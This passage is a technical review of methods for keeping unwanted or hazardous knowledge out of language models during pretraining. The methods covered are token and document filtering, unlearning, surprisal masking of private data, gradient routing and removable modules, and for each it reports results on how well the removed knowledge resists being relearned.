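Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Some models trained on everything, some without the documents that a classifier judged medical, and some with token filtering. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute $C_{\text{filtered}}$ reaches a certain loss on medical text, and ordinary training would reach the same loss with compute $C_{\text{ordinary}}$, then

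$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

Token removal, which replaces medical tokens with a placeholder, caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold at 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The 7,000-fold figure is approximate, and it probably relies on extending a curve beyond the models in the series. Under the usual rule for balancing model size against training data, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so one seven-thousandth of the compute would suit a model with about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest one trained. A model that was never trained to predict medical tokens will also have a high loss on them, regardless of what else it has learned about medicine.

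However, other tests support the result. The largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two medical exams, and showed no noticeable loss in science subjects outside biology and medicine. In free responses to health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models started discussing low temperatures.

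The researchers also tried to teach the models medicine afterwards. To match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text, the largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts activations. The multiple was 3 for loss masking, in which the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, and 1.5 for document filtering.

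The gap between removal and masking suggests that a model learns something from medical tokens it reads but is not trained to predict. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) uses this effect by masking the loss on high-risk tokens, so that the model learns to understand and respond to such text without learning to write it. The same effect is a weakness for a developer who wants the model not to have the knowledge at all.

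### The cost to biology

Document filtering discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in them were medical. It also missed medical tokens in the documents it didn't flag, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one.

To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models with many different thresholds. Among models with the same loss on medical text, those trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology text. Token filtering slightly reduced the largest model's scores on multiple-choice biology questions.

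Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, included token filtering as a baseline in a later study with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They measured how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers, compared with a model trained on everything. They also counted the medical tokens needed to bring the model's loss on medical text back to the unfiltered level. At the largest size, both filters removed 20% of the training tokens:

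| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Token filtering removed much more medicine than document filtering, but it also harmed biology more. With both filters, biology loss rose about a third as much as medical loss, and the two ratios were also close at the three smaller sizes, so these results don't show that token filtering is more selective. They don't refute Rathi and Radford's finding either, because Glarou and Jaggi compared filters that removed different amounts of medicine.

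DETER combines document filtering with gradient ascent during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. With DETER, the largest model needed about 20 times as much medical text to recover as it did with document filtering alone, but this was still only about 0.01% as much text as its original training used.

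Glarou and Jaggi also tried limiting the gradient ascent to medical tokens. This reduced the damage to biology but made the medical knowledge easier to restore. With their smallest model, recovery took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much text as after document filtering, compared with 3.05 times when gradient ascent covered whole documents. They suggest that errors in the token labels may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the most medical documents contain little besides medical content, so selecting tokens spares few harmless words.

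### What bad labels do

To measure the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of the probe's decisions. If the probe's accuracy is $a$ and they reversed a share $r$ of its decisions, the error rate becomes

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

When labels are 89% accurate, reversing one in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were poor.

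A developer can partly compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes more medical text but also more harmless text. Stricter filtering made models worse at everything, though it harmed larger models less, perhaps because they could learn the retained subjects from the remaining text.

The labels don't have to be very detailed. Rathi and Radford trained a token probe on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text around it. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, though the gap widened as models grew. In another test, they used a weak probe to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger probe outperformed the weak one when the labels were for tokens, but did worse when they were for documents. Hazardous subjects may need this improvement from weak to stronger probes, because existing autoencoders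 may not have suitable features for them.

Even perfect topic labels could miss text that contributes to a capability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that topic relevance is only a proxy for influence on a capability, since a passage can help a model recall a fact without mentioning it. They also think dual-use information is hard to filter well, and suggest that developers could give trusted users a separate, unfiltered model.

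Filtering may also work less well for stronger models. The annotators in this study were far more capable than the models whose training data they helped filter, and developers of the most capable models may not have that advantage. A capable model might learn a subject from a few examples that the filter missed, or from material that a user includes in the prompt.

### How the probe differs from surprisal

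Rathi and Radford did not test a surprisal filter, so their results don't show how much better the probe would do than one. The two methods differ in several ways that affect which tokens they select.

In "The virus spread through the office network", the surprisal of "virus" doesn't depend on the later word "network", which shows what kind of virus it is, but the probe can use both words. The probe was also trained on labelled phrases, while a method based on surprisal peaks needs an extra rule to select a whole phrase.

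The probe can detect medical terms that a model already predicts easily, which selecting tokens by surprisal would miss. Like any topic filter, though, it also flags harmless terms that every model should learn.

For unlearning, selecting tokens by surprisal takes less compute than selecting them by a model's representations. Most of this advantage disappears when filtering data before training, because both methods then have to run another model over the entire corpus. Choosing a good surprisal threshold requires some labels, although computing the scores does not.

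*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares surprisal with a trained token classifier, but on private information instead of hazardous knowledge. The surprisal method uses a public reference model that has not seen the private data and averages surprisal over short windows, often of four tokens. If a window's average is high enough, the method masks the loss on those tokens.

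They tested this by training a 20-billion-parameter model on programming conversations that contained 100 invented usernames, file paths, account numbers and recovery codes. An attacker who knew roughly three quarters of each value then tried 128 times to make the model complete it. Without masking, the attack recovered 66% of the values at least once. Surprisal masking reduced this to 2%, while randomly masking the same number of tokens left it at 66% or higher.

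The trained classifier, OpenAI Privacy Filter, did little to prevent the attack. OpenAI (2026) built it by converting an ordinary language model to use context on both sides of each token and training it on labelled spans. It looks for fixed categories of private information, and some of the invented values may not have fitted any of them.

On ordinary text containing 82 kinds of personal information, the order reversed. Surprisal reached an F1 of at most 0.286, the privacy filter reached 0.325, or 0.513 with a tuned threshold, and a classifier trained for the task reached 0.785. Tyagi and colleagues also report how well surprisal separated wanted from unwanted content in other settings. The units differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable:

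| What surprisal had to find | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Useless lines that an attacker added to code | 0.99 |
| Invented private values in code | 0.88 |
| Personal information in general text | 0.66 |
| Details that could reveal a person's identity | 0.57 |
| Information that a written policy prohibits | 0.53 |

Surprisal works best on content that looks out of place or that the reference model could not have learned. It was barely better than guessing in the last row, which is probably the closest to hazardous knowledge because a policy outside the text determines what is forbidden.

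Tyagi and colleagues also distinguish private content from sensitive content. An email address on a public web page may be sensitive, but a reference model could have learned it. Much hazardous knowledge is also sensitive but public, since the biology forget set in WMDP consists of published papers. Their success with secret codes is therefore weak evidence that their method can find dangerous facts in the scientific literature.

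Surprisal had a high AUROC (0.90) on real-looking passwords and keys in code, but its F1 was only 0.47 because any single threshold flagged too much ordinary code.

### Letting the model sort unlabelled text

A model still learns from the unwanted material that a filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of the same name, meant to limit the effect of those misses. The method reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject, directs what the model learns from labelled examples into that part, and deletes that part after training.

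Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version with three rules:

| Training text | Part of the network that makes predictions | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | all of it | reserved part only |
| Labelled as safe | everything except the reserved part | everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | all of it | all weights |

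For the case in the third row, Cloud and colleagues propose that the reserved part of the network absorbs most of the unwanted subject, which limits its spread to the rest. Once that part has learned to predict the subject from labelled text, it also helps predict unlabelled text on the same subject. The remaining errors are small, so the rest of the network has less to learn. Similarly, the factor $1-p$ weakens the gradient on tokens that a model already predicts well.

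One demonstration applied routing only to the token "California", directing what the model learned from it into a single number in the activations. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which were not routed.

They then tried 20 biological tokens, including "DNA" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They deleted the reserved part, repaired the model with a little ordinary training, and retrained it on two documents from WMDP's biology forget set. Its loss on other documents from that set was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement lowered the first figure only slightly, to 0.171.

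A short list of keywords therefore affected much more than the keywords themselves. If absorption works reliably, low recall matters less for a locator than it does for filtering. Precision still matters. The keyword list included "cell", and because the method ignored context, it would have treated a prison cell like a blood cell. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that some problems will require context.

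Shilov and colleagues measured how much unwanted knowledge a network learned outside its reserved part. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on the same English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share was smaller in larger models, but even the largest model they tested was tiny.

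They also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the site's article topics as labels. At any given level of general performance, the model had less biology knowledge than after document filtering. The method needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text after either this method or strict document filtering, and 13 million after RMU.

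*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programming. With complete labels, the results were close to those of document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With labels for only half the data, document filtering left the model with as much knowledge of the removed subjects as 85% of ordinary training would have given it. The modular method reduced this to 60%, still far from complete removal. Roland and colleagues warn that capabilities that overlap substantially may be impossible to separate with any method.

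The two later studies also differ on which tokens become harder to predict after deletion. Roland and colleagues found that most of the added loss fell on a small number of specialised tokens, while Shilov and colleagues found that it was spread widely across biology articles. Selecting a few tokens might capture most of a subject if the loss is concentrated, but would miss much of it if the loss is widely spread.
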